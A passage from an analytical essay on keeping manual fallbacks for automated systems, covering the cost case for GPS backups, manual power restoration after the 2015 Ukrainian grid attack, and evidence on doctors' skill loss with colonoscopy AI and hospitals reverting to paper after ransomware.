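Few owners have estimated the value of a fallback, but DHS funded an attempt to do so. *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study of civilian uses of GPS, concluded that the government could not easily justify paying for a full national backup.

They first estimated what a day without GPS would cost each of 16 sectors, assuming that people would use the backups and workarounds they already had. They put the total for a nationwide outage at $785 million to $1,318 million a day. They then worked out which sectors each possible backup could serve, since many backups lack the necessary accuracy or range. No affordable system, for example, could guide farm machinery precisely across the whole Midwest. Finally, they compared the losses each backup would prevent with its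 cost.

Their main test was a solar storm that disrupts all satellite navigation for three days. They expected such a storm about once a century, so each figure in the last column of the table is a tenth of the figure in the column before it.

| Backup | Main uses it could support | Losses prevented in one storm | Expected saving per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| eLoran, timing only | Power grid, finance | $54 million | $5 million |
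| eLoran, timing and position | The same, plus boats and ships | $432 million | $43 million |
| Local transmitters for ports and mines (Locata) | Container ports, mining | $783 million | $78 million |
| City beacons that phones can receive (NextNav) | Road freight, phone users, emergency services, timing | $804–987 million | $80–99 million |
| Other countries' satellites | None, because the storm affects them too | 0 | 0 |

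A system covering much of the country would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars, so none of these comes close to paying for itself. Most of the saving from eLoran also depends on pleasure-boat owners, who have historically been careful with money, buying receivers.

The same figures give a rough check on the Loran decision. If an upgraded Loran could prevent $144 million of losses a day, it would be worth $40 million a year to keep if GPS failed nationwide for one day every three and a half years. If only the timing signal were useful, GPS would have to fail for more than two days every year. Mason and colleagues expected solar storms to cause about three days of disruption a century. By that standard the government was right to close Loran, even though it acted before finishing its own study. Loran would have been worth keeping only if their loss estimates were about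 nine times too low, even without counting the cost of completing the upgrade. Military uses, which the study left out, might change the answer.

Local jamming does less damage. An attack on every sector around Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost $5 million to $13 million a day. The study gives different figures in different places for how many such attacks would justify a backup: more than a hundred a decade, about twenty a decade, and several dozen a year. The authors knew of no such attacks, so the discrepancy did not affect their conclusion, but it would matter to anyone who expected attacks to become common.

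Mason and colleagues did find four narrower measures that were cost-effective or nearly so:

- The government could share information about disruptions and set standards for equipment that relies on GPS.
- States and cities could fine people who use jammers, which only a federal agency could do at the time.
- A backup could supply timing alone, which is much cheaper than supplying position as well. It would pay if nationwide outages averaged about a day a year.
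- Public money could extend commercial positioning systems beyond the profitable city centres.

They assume in their estimates that no industry will throw away the backups it already has. Without those backups and people's ability to adapt, they write, simple estimates of the damage run to billions of dollars a day. The study is therefore poor evidence for giving up old skills and equipment, since a new backup looks unnecessary largely because the old ones are still there. The authors urge the government not to encourage anyone to give these up. But each owner can save money by dropping its own backup while counting on everyone else's, and if enough did so, the estimates would no longer hold.

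### The critics' reply

Inside GNSS's *PNT*, a column in a trade magazine for satellite navigation, objected that the RAND study dismissed most threats as small or brief while admitting that nobody had the data to assign defensible probabilities. Outsiders also cannot check the costs of the alternatives, because those costs are trade secrets. Karen Van Dyke, an official at the Department of Transportation, agreed with RAND about monitoring for interference but thought it had played down the need for signals that receivers can authenticate. She also wanted the federal government to do more to set standards and test equipment.

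The secrecy is a real weakness, although the gap between costs and savings is wide enough that a fairly large error would not close it. The missing probabilities matter less, because the paper also reports how often GPS would have to fail for a backup to pay for itself, and readers can judge whether that is plausible.

Estimates of the daily losses are easier to dispute. The British government estimates that 24 hours without satellite navigation would cost the UK £1.4 billion, more than RAND's highest estimate for a far larger economy. The estimates probably differ partly because of their assumptions about drivers. Mason and colleagues assume that most people know the way to work and the shops, whereas a British study they discuss predicted that the worst losses would come from congested roads and slower emergency services. Settling this would require a long outage in a large city, or at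 least a trial in which a sample of drivers went without satellite navigation.

### Interference since the study

Interference has since become routine in some parts of the world. The UN's aviation agency counted 36,253 cases between January 2023 and September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that spoofing affected 41,000 flights in one month, according to EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows*. These cases test three of RAND's assumptions.

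One assumption was that the police would find anyone who jammed GPS within days. That does not hold when the jammer is a foreign state. Interference disrupted Dutch aviation on 9 November 2026, and *Likely Russian Naval Jamming Hits Netherlands* (2026), from the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, blames a Russian ship. The foundation campaigns for GPS backups, so it has an interest in the claim, but others also suspect Russia of similar jamming around the Baltic. The Netherlands has little prospect of fining a foreign navy, so it may have to live with interference for as long as the other side wants to continue.

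RAND also assumed that important equipment would check GPS against other sources and so detect spoofing. On 29 January 2026, seven ships approaching Long Beach, the site of RAND's scenario, reported losing GPS within an hour. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, found that the ships' tracking equipment had broadcast false positions and that one container ship appeared to exceed 100 knots, a speed that a simple check would have rejected. Mason and colleagues had expected some owners to skip such checks, and argued that those owners would be unlikely to use another signal either.

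The assumption that people would cope has held up best. All the ships off Long Beach reached port safely. Katola (2026) reports in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves* that when interference disrupted a Finnair flight's approach to Kuopio, Finland, in November 2026, the crew climbed away and landed from another direction, still on time. Neither was a hard test. The Long Beach disruption lasted no more than an hour on a clear night, and its likely cause was an American military test. Several days of disruption in fog would better test whether crews can still navigate without GPS. Haley, a former harbour pilot, and Goward, RNTF's president, recommend regular practice without it.

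A solar storm in January 2026 was milder than the one RAND modelled. For parts of three days, aircraft in the United States lost the satellite corrections they need for the most precise GPS approaches, but less precise approaches still worked, according to Lawrence.

Most of this supports RAND's conclusion for the United States, where even RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026) says interference is not yet a huge problem. The conclusion applies poorly to countries within range of a hostile state's transmitters, because their outages may be frequent and last as long as the conflict.

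### Rebuilding in Britain and the United States

Britain has decided to build a backup for satellite navigation and timing. The UK government's *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £155 million in November 2025 for more resilient navigation and timing, including £71 million to begin work on eLoran and £68 million for a network of atomic clocks that can distribute time without satellites. In March 2026 the government put the investment in that network at £180 million, according to RNTF's *UK Invests £180 Million in National Timing Centre to Back Up GNSS* (2026).

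The eLoran plan suggests how long rebuilding takes. The government first proposed the system in October 2023, and the contract would run from April 2027 to December 2030, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the official procurement site. Without delays, the project would take about seven years from proposal to completion, even though the country already has one working station. China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia never had to rebuild because they kept their Loran networks running, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026).

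American plans are less definite. A House subcommittee held a hearing on alternatives to GPS in June 2026, and in November the Space Force hired the satellite company OneWeb to provide positioning and timing, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). A Pentagon official has also spoken of "ground-based GPS" for military bases, but did not say whether civilians could use it.

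Closing Loran has saved the United States at most about $670 million in running costs since 2010, which might pay for much of a new eLoran network. But Congress ordered a timing backup eight years ago, and agreeing to pay for one has taken longer than Britain expects to spend building its own. A new network would also need users. Britain is funding the development of eLoran receivers as well as transmitters, which may help it avoid the standoff with manufacturers that left American eLoran without customers.

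## Electricity grids: restoring power by hand

Only some of the work of running an electricity grid leaves time for people to step in. After a short circuit, equipment has to disconnect the damaged line within about a tenth of a second. But reconnecting a town after a blackout can take hours, and people can still do it by hand if they have working switches and know the network. Crews in Ukraine did so in 2015, after hackers cut off the power and left the power companies without a control system they could trust.

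### Ukraine, December 2015

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected more than 50 substations belonging to three regional distribution companies, and about 225,000 customers lost power. Substations lower the voltage of electricity from the main grid and send it on towards homes and businesses. Control rooms normally operate the substations' circuit breakers, which are large switches, remotely. The companies sent engineers to operate the breakers by hand and restored power in six hours, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

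Restoration took three to six hours across all the companies. One of them, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers at about 3:30 p.m. and had reconnected everyone by 6:56 p.m., according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation that analysed the attack.

Restoring the automation took much longer. Idaho National Laboratory notes that the companies were still running substations by hand more than two months later, and *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) also describes months of manual operation. Lee and Conway, who both investigated the attack, say in *Ten Years After Ukraine’s Power Grid Cyberattack* that the automation was lost for "almost a year". Lee runs a company that sells security for industrial systems, but the longer figure is consistent with the earlier accounts, which cover only the first months.

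A manual fallback that can restore power in an evening may therefore have to keep the grid running for most of a year. Keeping one person at each of 50 substations round the clock would take 8,400 hours of work a week, or 210 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for leave and sickness. The Ukrainian companies may have needed far fewer, since one crew can look after several quiet sites, but even that takes people away from repairs and maintenance.

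The blackout did limited harm, partly by luck. Sobczak and Behr report that the day was unusually mild, with temperatures above 10°C in much of the country, and that hospitals and important government buildings had backup generators. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rated the effect on the national power system as low, because the outage was short and only a small share of Ukraine's customers lost power.

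### Why the takeover worked

The companies' staff could still operate the breakers by hand and were close enough to reach them. Lee and Conway say the operators still knew how to run the network manually and were used to restoring it after lightning strikes and equipment failures. Keeping this fallback probably cost the companies little extra, because a distribution company needs field crews for ordinary faults anyway.

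The main weakness was a lack of information. Control room operators could no longer see the state of the network, and problems with the phone system made it harder for responders to communicate. Crews who knew their substations could work with less guidance, but somebody still had to know which lines were safe to energise.

The number of crews limits how fast any company can do this. If each substation takes a crew an hour and a half, including travel, 13 crews can reconnect 50 substations in six hours, and seven crews can do it in 12. These figures are illustrative, but a utility could get its own by timing a drill.

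The crews also had a working grid to reconnect to. The attack hit regional distribution, so the power stations and high-voltage lines that supplied the three companies were still running, and automatic equipment elsewhere kept supply and demand in balance. The crews therefore only had to close the breakers to restore power.

### Would a more automated grid have recovered more slowly?

Many Americans concluded that Ukraine had recovered quickly because its grid was old-fashioned. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' report *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019) says the attack "could well have been worse", but Ukraine relied on manual technology more than most American utilities did. WORLD's *Cyberattack in Ukraine exposes U.S. power grid vulnerabilities* quotes Ted Koppel, a former television news anchor who had written a book about the grid's weaknesses, as saying that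 Americans "can't do the same thing" because balancing supply and demand requires a system run on the internet.

Koppel confuses closing breakers at a local substation with balancing a national grid by hand. The Ukrainian crews did only the first, and an American crew would need to do only the first as long as the main grid was still running.

E-ISAC and SANS found that the three Ukrainian companies were attractive targets because their distribution systems were so automated, with breakers at many substations that a control room could open remotely. It is therefore misleading to picture the network as antiquated. The companies had also kept the ability to switch by hand. American utilities may well have been more automated still, but the speed of the Ukrainian recovery is evidence for keeping a manual fallback and poor evidence against automating.

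SANS made a more careful version of the claim in its first analysis, warning that utilities more reliant on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their networks by hand. That is plausible if they have removed hand controls or cut their field crews. Their crews may also have less practice. Sobczak and Behr note that many Ukrainians lived with electricity rationing for much of the 1990s, and that the mostly rural areas affected were used to interruptions. Crews on a more reliable grid have fewer chances to restore power, which is another example of the irony Bainbridge described.

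No one has switched off remote control at utilities with different levels of automation and timed their crews as they reconnected similar numbers of substations, which would show how automation affects the speed of manual restoration. A second attack on Ukraine provides little evidence. In December 2016 hackers opened every breaker at a transmission station north of Kyiv, and operators restored power about an hour later (Greenberg, 2019, *New clues show how Russia’s grid hackers aimed for physical destruction*). Transmission stations handle higher voltages than distribution substations, but this attack hit one site, compared with more than 50 in the first.

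While the automation works, the opposite of the claim is probably true. After an ordinary fault, operators who can close a breaker remotely do not have to wait for a crew to drive to it.

### The American study of analogue backups

Senators introduced the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act in 2016, within six months of the Ukrainian attack. One of them, Martin Heinrich, wanted the government to study how "retro" technology could isolate the most important control systems (Office of Senator Heinrich, *Heinrich Renews Push to Protect Energy Grid From Cyber Attacks*). Security Today's *Senate Passes Bill To Explore ‘Analog’ Solutions to Securing America’s Energy Grid* (2019) described the bill as a plan to protect the grid with "manual procedures". After several attempts, it became law in December 2019 as section 5726 of the defence authorisation act for 2020.

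The law ordered a two-year pilot programme at the national laboratories, with energy companies taking part voluntarily. Under its text, which CustomsMobile reproduces, the programme had to look for new kinds of vulnerability and evaluate ways of isolating critical systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems" and physical controls. The text did not mention human operators, and analogue equipment can be fully automatic. An electromechanical relay, for example, has no software for a hacker to change, but it can disconnect a faulty line without an operator, so it does not keep people in practice.

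Congress authorised $10 million for the pilot programme and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, but an authorisation only permits later spending. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the full $11.5 million would be spent between 2020 and 2024 if Congress provided the money.

The Department of Energy set up a task force, and 35 organisations contributed. Its main results appear in the Department of Energy's *CESER’s Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI ETF) Shares Jointly-Developed Work* (2022):

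- 20 new categories of security vulnerability in industrial control systems
- a reference design for the control systems of electricity companies, with versions for four settings
- a searchable table of more than 75 security standards
- a national strategy for "cyber-informed engineering", which means considering cyberattacks from the start when designing physical systems

None of these is a tested analogue or human-operated backup. Some results were still drafts when the task force finished, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing Energy Infrastructure Executive Task Force (SEI-ETF)*. The laboratories may have done more than they published, because the law keeps what companies share under the programme from the public.

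The engineering strategy comes closest to the original idea. It includes manual controls and limits on digital functions among a design team's options, according to Industrial Cyber's *New DOE CIE Strategy builds cybersecurity practices into design life cycle*. In *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, Idaho National Laboratory has since applied the approach to processes that run with little or no human intervention. A designer can follow this advice by including a hand-operated valve or switch in a new plant, which is far cheaper than adding one later. But a utility deciding whether to keep its existing hand controls also needs to know what they cost to maintain and how quickly its crews could use them, and the published results cover neither. The law also gave the government no new power to require hand controls.

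### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during severe winter weather, cyberattacks hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that supplies heat to nearly 500,000 people. The attacks disrupted communications, but electricity generation and heat supply continued (Paganini, 2026, *Cyberattacks Disrupt Communications at Wind, Solar, and Heat Facilities in Poland*). In August 2026, CERT Polska (2026), the national computer emergency team, disclosed that attackers had also targeted a second heat and power plant that month.

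Wind and solar farms can keep producing under their own local controls when they lose contact with a control room. Like a safe stop, this gives engineers time to respond. The attacks therefore did not test whether people could have run the sites by hand, but they did expose another problem. Grid operators sometimes need the farms to reduce their output, and without communications someone may have to drive to each site. That is manageable for 30 farms on a day when the grid has room for their power, but it would be much harder for thousands of small sites on a sunny day with low demand.

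### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 had an ordinary technical cause and was much larger than any in Ukraine. Voltage rose too high, and generators disconnected to prevent damage, which pushed the voltage up further. The grid in both countries collapsed less than half a minute after the first large losses of generation.

The operators then had to rebuild the grid because there was no live network to reconnect to. They brought in power from France and Morocco and started hydroelectric plants that need no outside supply. They energised the network in sections and reconnected customers gradually to keep demand from getting far ahead of generation. Restoring the transmission network took about 12 hours in Portugal and nearly 16 in Spain.

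People directed this work, but they relied on automatic equipment to hold each section steady as they enlarged it. Their task would have been far harder if the cause of the blackout had also disabled that equipment or the communications between control rooms and power stations.

### Tasks too fast for people

A power grid must operate in real time. An Energy Department official told senators in testimony that delay is "unacceptable for many applications". The table gives typical time limits for the main tasks.

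| Task | Time available | What people can do without the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a line after a short circuit | About 0.1 seconds | Keep the line switched off, or accept the danger |
| Disconnect some customers to stop a collapse | About a second | Disconnect customers in advance |
| Correct a generator's speed and voltage | Fractions of a second to seconds | Run a few suitable machines, with larger swings |
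| Share changes in demand among power stations | Seconds to minutes | Telephone the stations and keep more capacity in reserve |
| Reconnect substations | Minutes to hours | Do the whole job by hand |

A short calculation shows why the second task is out of reach. European grids run at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), set by the speed of their spinning generators. When supply falls short of demand, the generators slow down, and the frequency at first falls at a rate of roughly

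50 × *p* / (2*H*) Hz per second

Here *p* is the share of supply lost. *H* measures inertia as the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could meet full demand. If a grid with an *H* of 4 seconds loses a tenth of its supply, the frequency falls by about 0.6 Hz per second. Without any other response, it takes 1.6 seconds to reach 49 Hz, where relays in continental Europe start disconnecting customers. If *H* is only 2 seconds, it takes 0.8 seconds, which is barely enough time for an operator to notice the alarm.

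Inertia tends to fall as wind and solar power replace conventional power stations, because most wind and solar farms connect to the grid through electronics. People also cannot operate these electronics by hand. An engineer can roughly regulate a water turbine by adjusting the flow of water, but the inverter that connects a solar farm to the grid switches thousands of times a second.

How much service people could maintain depends on what has failed. Britain had 7% to 9% of its normal capacity when staff typed in flight plans by hand, whereas the Ukrainian companies restored power to all their customers because they had lost only remote control. If grid operators also lost the systems that coordinate power stations, they would have to keep more generators in reserve and send less power down each line, to leave room for errors. They might also have to split the grid into smaller islands, some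 of which could go without power for part of the day. If part of the grid lost its automatic protection against short circuits, the safe course would be to shut that part down.

### Official guidance on manual operation

After the attack in Ukraine, CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, issued an alert titled *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. It advised companies to make and practise plans for running or safely shutting down their processes without a control system they can trust. The agency said these plans should assume that the system is actively working against safe operation. This is harder than coping with a system that has stopped, because the readings on the screen may be false. Crews would need to check gauges at the site or have a colleague look at the breaker.

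The advice has since become more explicit about practice. In May 2025 CISA and three other federal bodies advised owners of industrial systems to practise and maintain the ability to run them manually, and to test their backup arrangements routinely. In December 2025 CISA and its foreign partners published guidance on using AI in such systems, which added that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. All of this is only advice, and it doesn't set a minimum amount of practice.

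Operators also need permission to use the fallback before an attack becomes obvious. Lee and Conway argue that a utility might reasonably respond to signs of tampering by cutting power to a line or reducing a generator's output, as some already do when wildfire risk is high. Customers would then lose power because of a suspicion that might be wrong, so managers should decide in advance who can give the order and on what evidence.

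Many small American utilities need a state regulator's approval to spend money on cybersecurity, according to Lee and Conway, and people disagree about whether local customers should pay for what is partly national defence. The same question arises for field crews and hand-operated switches. Hospitals, water works and military bases also benefit from them, so a small utility that has to pay for them alone will probably keep too few.

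## Hospitals: detecting disease without AI and working on paper

Hospital staff need both skill and information to work without automated systems, and they can lose either. Doctors who use AI to detect disease may get worse at detecting it on their own. When computers fail, staff still know how to treat patients, but they can't see test results, prescriptions or medical histories. Researchers have looked for lost skill mainly in colonoscopy. Ransomware attacks in Ireland and the United States cut hospitals off from their information for weeks or months.

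### Colonoscopy before and after AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems are meant to raise the rate by marking suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

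Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 as part of a trial. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unaided colonoscopies with those from the three months before the AI was introduced. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the system.

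The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before the AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. After it was introduced, they found them in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower when adjusted for differences between the patients.

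The doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after). But they found only about 90 in total, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

### Lost skill or something else

The study had no comparison centres without AI during the same months, so anything else that changed over the winter could have contributed to the decline.

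| Other explanation | What the study shows |
|---|---|
| Different patients | More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger. The adjustment covers age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. |
| Workload | Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. |
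| Less effort | There are no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. |
| Chance | The two centres with the highest rates beforehand fell the most, as they would if those rates had been unusually high by luck. |

Three months also seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and focused without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected AI support.

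Lost attention might be easier to restore than lost skill, but a reminder that the AI is off may not be enough. The Polish doctors could see whether it was on, and they still found fewer adenomas on days when it was off. Models of skill loss predict a decline like this. Gan and Gan consider the study the closest observation to what they model, but they accept that it cannot separate the effect of skill from that of effort or a change in patients.

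In one of several letters the journal published about the Polish study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or judging which growths matter. They consider this harmless if hospitals preserve the abilities that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. The study did not measure whether the doctors got better at those other tasks. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov worried about sessile serrated lesions, precancerous growths that look different from ordinary adenomas and that the study did not count. The researchers who ran the study agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions. They described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

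### Later studies

The main follow-up found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

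| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 with more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while using AI was statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, so a moderate loss is possible. These doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much and may have had little to lose.

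The two studies also differed in timing. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, and their unaided colonoscopies were spread over several months. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. That would be reassuring for a long outage, but if recovery takes weeks, it would do little for patients examined in the first days.

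A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years after they began using AI. Their detection rate without AI did not decline, and it improved among those who were already good at finding adenomas. But ordinary learning over that time could hide a loss of skill caused by the AI. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection* (2026), pointed out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers per patient without AI as with it. The letter suggests that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. However, the study was observational, so other differences between the two groups of patients may explain the gap.

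Doctors who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish trainees taught with AI later scored better on quality measures than those taught without it. But the study compared only six doctors, so one unusually good trainee could account for much of the difference.

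The evidence for lost skill in colonoscopy rests mainly on one study. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of lost skill anywhere in clinical medicine.

### What AI adds to screening

Doctors miss 20% to 26% of adenomas in routine practice, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, a 2026 review. A meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials, cited in the Polish study, found that AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Two others found that AI more than halved the share of adenomas missed, according to *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer*.

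If these trials are right, the benefit is much larger than the loss. Suppose that AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 points while it is working, and that doctors do 6 points worse than they used to whenever it is off. If it is off for 5% of colonoscopies, the average rate still rises by

0.95 × 8.1 − 0.05 × 6.0 = 7.4 points

The AI would have to be off for more than 57% of colonoscopies before the loss outweighed the gain.

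Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit of AI. If doctors who use AI on some days do worse on the others, a trial that compares the two kinds of day will make the AI look better than it is. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%, which was 2.9 points above the unaided rate in the same months but 3.1 points below the rate before doctors had the AI. If the AI caused the 3.1-point drop, it reduced detection even on the days when doctors used it. After adjustment, however, that drop was small enough to be due to chance.

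The Norwegian study avoids this problem because its first phase came before the doctors had used the AI. It found a gain of 7.6 points for less experienced doctors and none for experienced ones. Other trials suggest that the benefit depends on how good the doctors already are. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* includes the abstract of a trial of 1,373 patients, in which doctors found adenomas in 54.7% of patients with AI and 53.9% without it, although they found more serrated lesions with AI. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a 2026 trial at centres with high detection rates, found no clear overall gain but did find a benefit for junior doctors.

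Most of the additional adenomas found with AI are tiny. Doctors using AI also remove 11% to 39% more growths that turn out to be harmless, and no randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces bowel cancer or deaths from it, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*. Nobody has shown that the Polish decline led to more cancers either. The benefit of using AI and the harm from the decline therefore both depend on how well the detection rate predicts cancer when many of the growths are small.

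### Ireland's return to paper

On 14 May 2021 criminals used ransomware to encrypt much of the computer system of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health services. The HSE switched off its whole network to contain the attack. Many staff went back to pen and paper, according to PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the official review.

Of the country's 54 acute hospitals, 31 cancelled services, according to The Stack. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by the state auditor, and the PwC review describe what happened to several of them:

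- Five centres stopped giving radiotherapy, and the HSE arranged for private hospitals to provide urgent care.
- Hospitals could still take X-rays, but staff could not see a patient's earlier images or send new ones to other hospitals.
- Blood tests took longer.
- Staff in community clinics lost access to appointment lists, patients' contact details and treatment plans.

Restoring the computers took 130 days, though about half of the applications were working again after a month. The attackers published the decryption key after six days, although the HSE had refused to pay the ransom of almost $20 million. Without the key, the recovery would probably have taken much longer.

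Working on paper delayed admissions and discharges and made it harder for staff to hand over patients. Paper forms also do not prompt staff to fill in missing items, so they may never have recorded some of the information they needed. Once the computers were back, staff had to type in the paper notes and match patients' temporary record numbers to their old files. The HSE reported that some data were permanently lost.

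The staff improvised well, but nobody had planned or rehearsed for losing all of the HSE's systems. Its emergency plans covered events such as storms and pandemics, and assumed that those systems would keep working. Where hospitals had recovery plans, staff often could not read them because there were no printed copies. PwC thought that the services still using paper records arguably coped best. They had never automated their records, so their staff did not have to switch to an unfamiliar method.

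The HSE spent €51 million dealing with the attack in 2021. That figure excludes hospitals run by independent bodies and the time staff spent keeping paper records and typing them in afterwards. The HSE also estimated that better cybersecurity would cost almost €657 million over seven years, but most of that would go towards preventing and containing attacks, so the estimate is a poor guide to the cost of keeping a paper fallback ready. Taxpayers covered the financial cost, while patients faced delays. The auditor could not say how many cancellations the attack caused, because Covid-19 was also disrupting appointments, and concluded that nobody had determined the attack's long-term effect on patient care.

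### Nurses who had never worked on paper

On 8 May 2024 a ransomware attack hit Ascension, a Catholic group with 140 hospitals in the United States. Some hospitals diverted ambulances, and patients had to postpone tests (Murphy, 2024). Staff in Florida used paper records for nearly four weeks (WUSF, 2024). Ascension had restored electronic records at all its hospitals by 14 June, 37 days after the attack, but warned that information recorded during the outage might be temporarily unavailable (Danford, 2024, *Ascension announces full EHR restoration after cyberattack disruption*).

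More than a dozen doctors and nurses told KFF Health News and Michigan Public about lost or delayed lab results, medication errors and missing safety checks (*Experts: US Hospitals Prone to Cyberattacks Like One That Hurt Patient Care at Ascension*). Privacy laws kept the reporters from checking these accounts against patients' records, and Ascension declined to answer questions about them. The accounts show which kinds of errors staff noticed, but not how common the errors were or how many patients they harmed.

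Diavolo (2024) reports in *Hard Reboot*, an article in a nurses' union magazine, that many of the newer nurses had never charted on paper. At a hospital in Wichita, Kansas, older colleagues organised a crash course before the end of the first day's shift. Carol Samsel, a nurse for almost 40 years, recalled telling them where to write each assessment and to cross out the rest of the page so that nobody could add to it later. For the first few days, someone who had charted on paper before was always on the unit.

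The basics of paper charting therefore seem quick to learn, unlike flying by hand at high altitude or finding adenomas. But the hospital could teach them quickly only because it still employed people who knew how to chart on paper. Nurses also had to work without the computer's automatic checks, and some said that managers replaced procedures the nurses had only just learned. At another Wichita hospital, all the test results for an intensive care unit came out of one printer, which nurses had to visit between patients, and more practice at charting would not have removed that bottleneck.

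### Do drills and AI-free sessions work?

After the attack, nurses at several Ascension hospitals improved their supplies for the next outage. One unit replaced a cardboard box of paper forms with a larger plastic tub, and another hospital put updated binders on carts in every unit. In Austin, Texas, a new committee began to standardise the binders. In Ireland, PwC recommended annual exercises, printed copies of plans, and procedures for working without computers for several weeks.

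The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect. Irish staff spent the first days of the outage compiling phone lists and deciding which systems to restore first, both of which they could have done in advance. The HSE could still post instructions for staff on its public website because, after previous computer failures, it had made the site less dependent on its own network.

Short, routine outages do not seem to provide enough practice. The Wichita nurses were used to losing their computers during software updates, but many of the newer ones had never charted on paper. Hospitals could test whether longer drills help by having randomly chosen wards work a whole shift on paper, including the handover. In the next planned outage, they could compare those wards with the others on how quickly results reached patients' doctors and how many entries were missing.

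Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI for doctors who use it, either in routine work or in simulation. The doctors in the Polish study still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without AI after its introduction, far more than practice sessions would provide, but their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the decline, working without AI some of the time did not prevent it. Sessions with feedback on what the doctor missed might work better, but that needs a trial.

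Practising without AI on real patients also means missing some adenomas. If AI adds 8.1 percentage points to the detection rate, doctors who do one colonoscopy in ten without it will find adenomas in about 8 fewer of every 1,000 patients they examine. Experienced doctors who gain little from AI could practise this way with almost no harm to their patients. Trainees gain more from AI, so they would do better to practise on simulators or recorded examinations.

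Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track detection rates with and without AI separately. This is cheap, but a clear result requires many patients. A hospital would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Smaller clinics could pool their results or test their doctors on recordings in which experts have already marked every adenoma.

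## Lifts and driverless cars: removing the human controls

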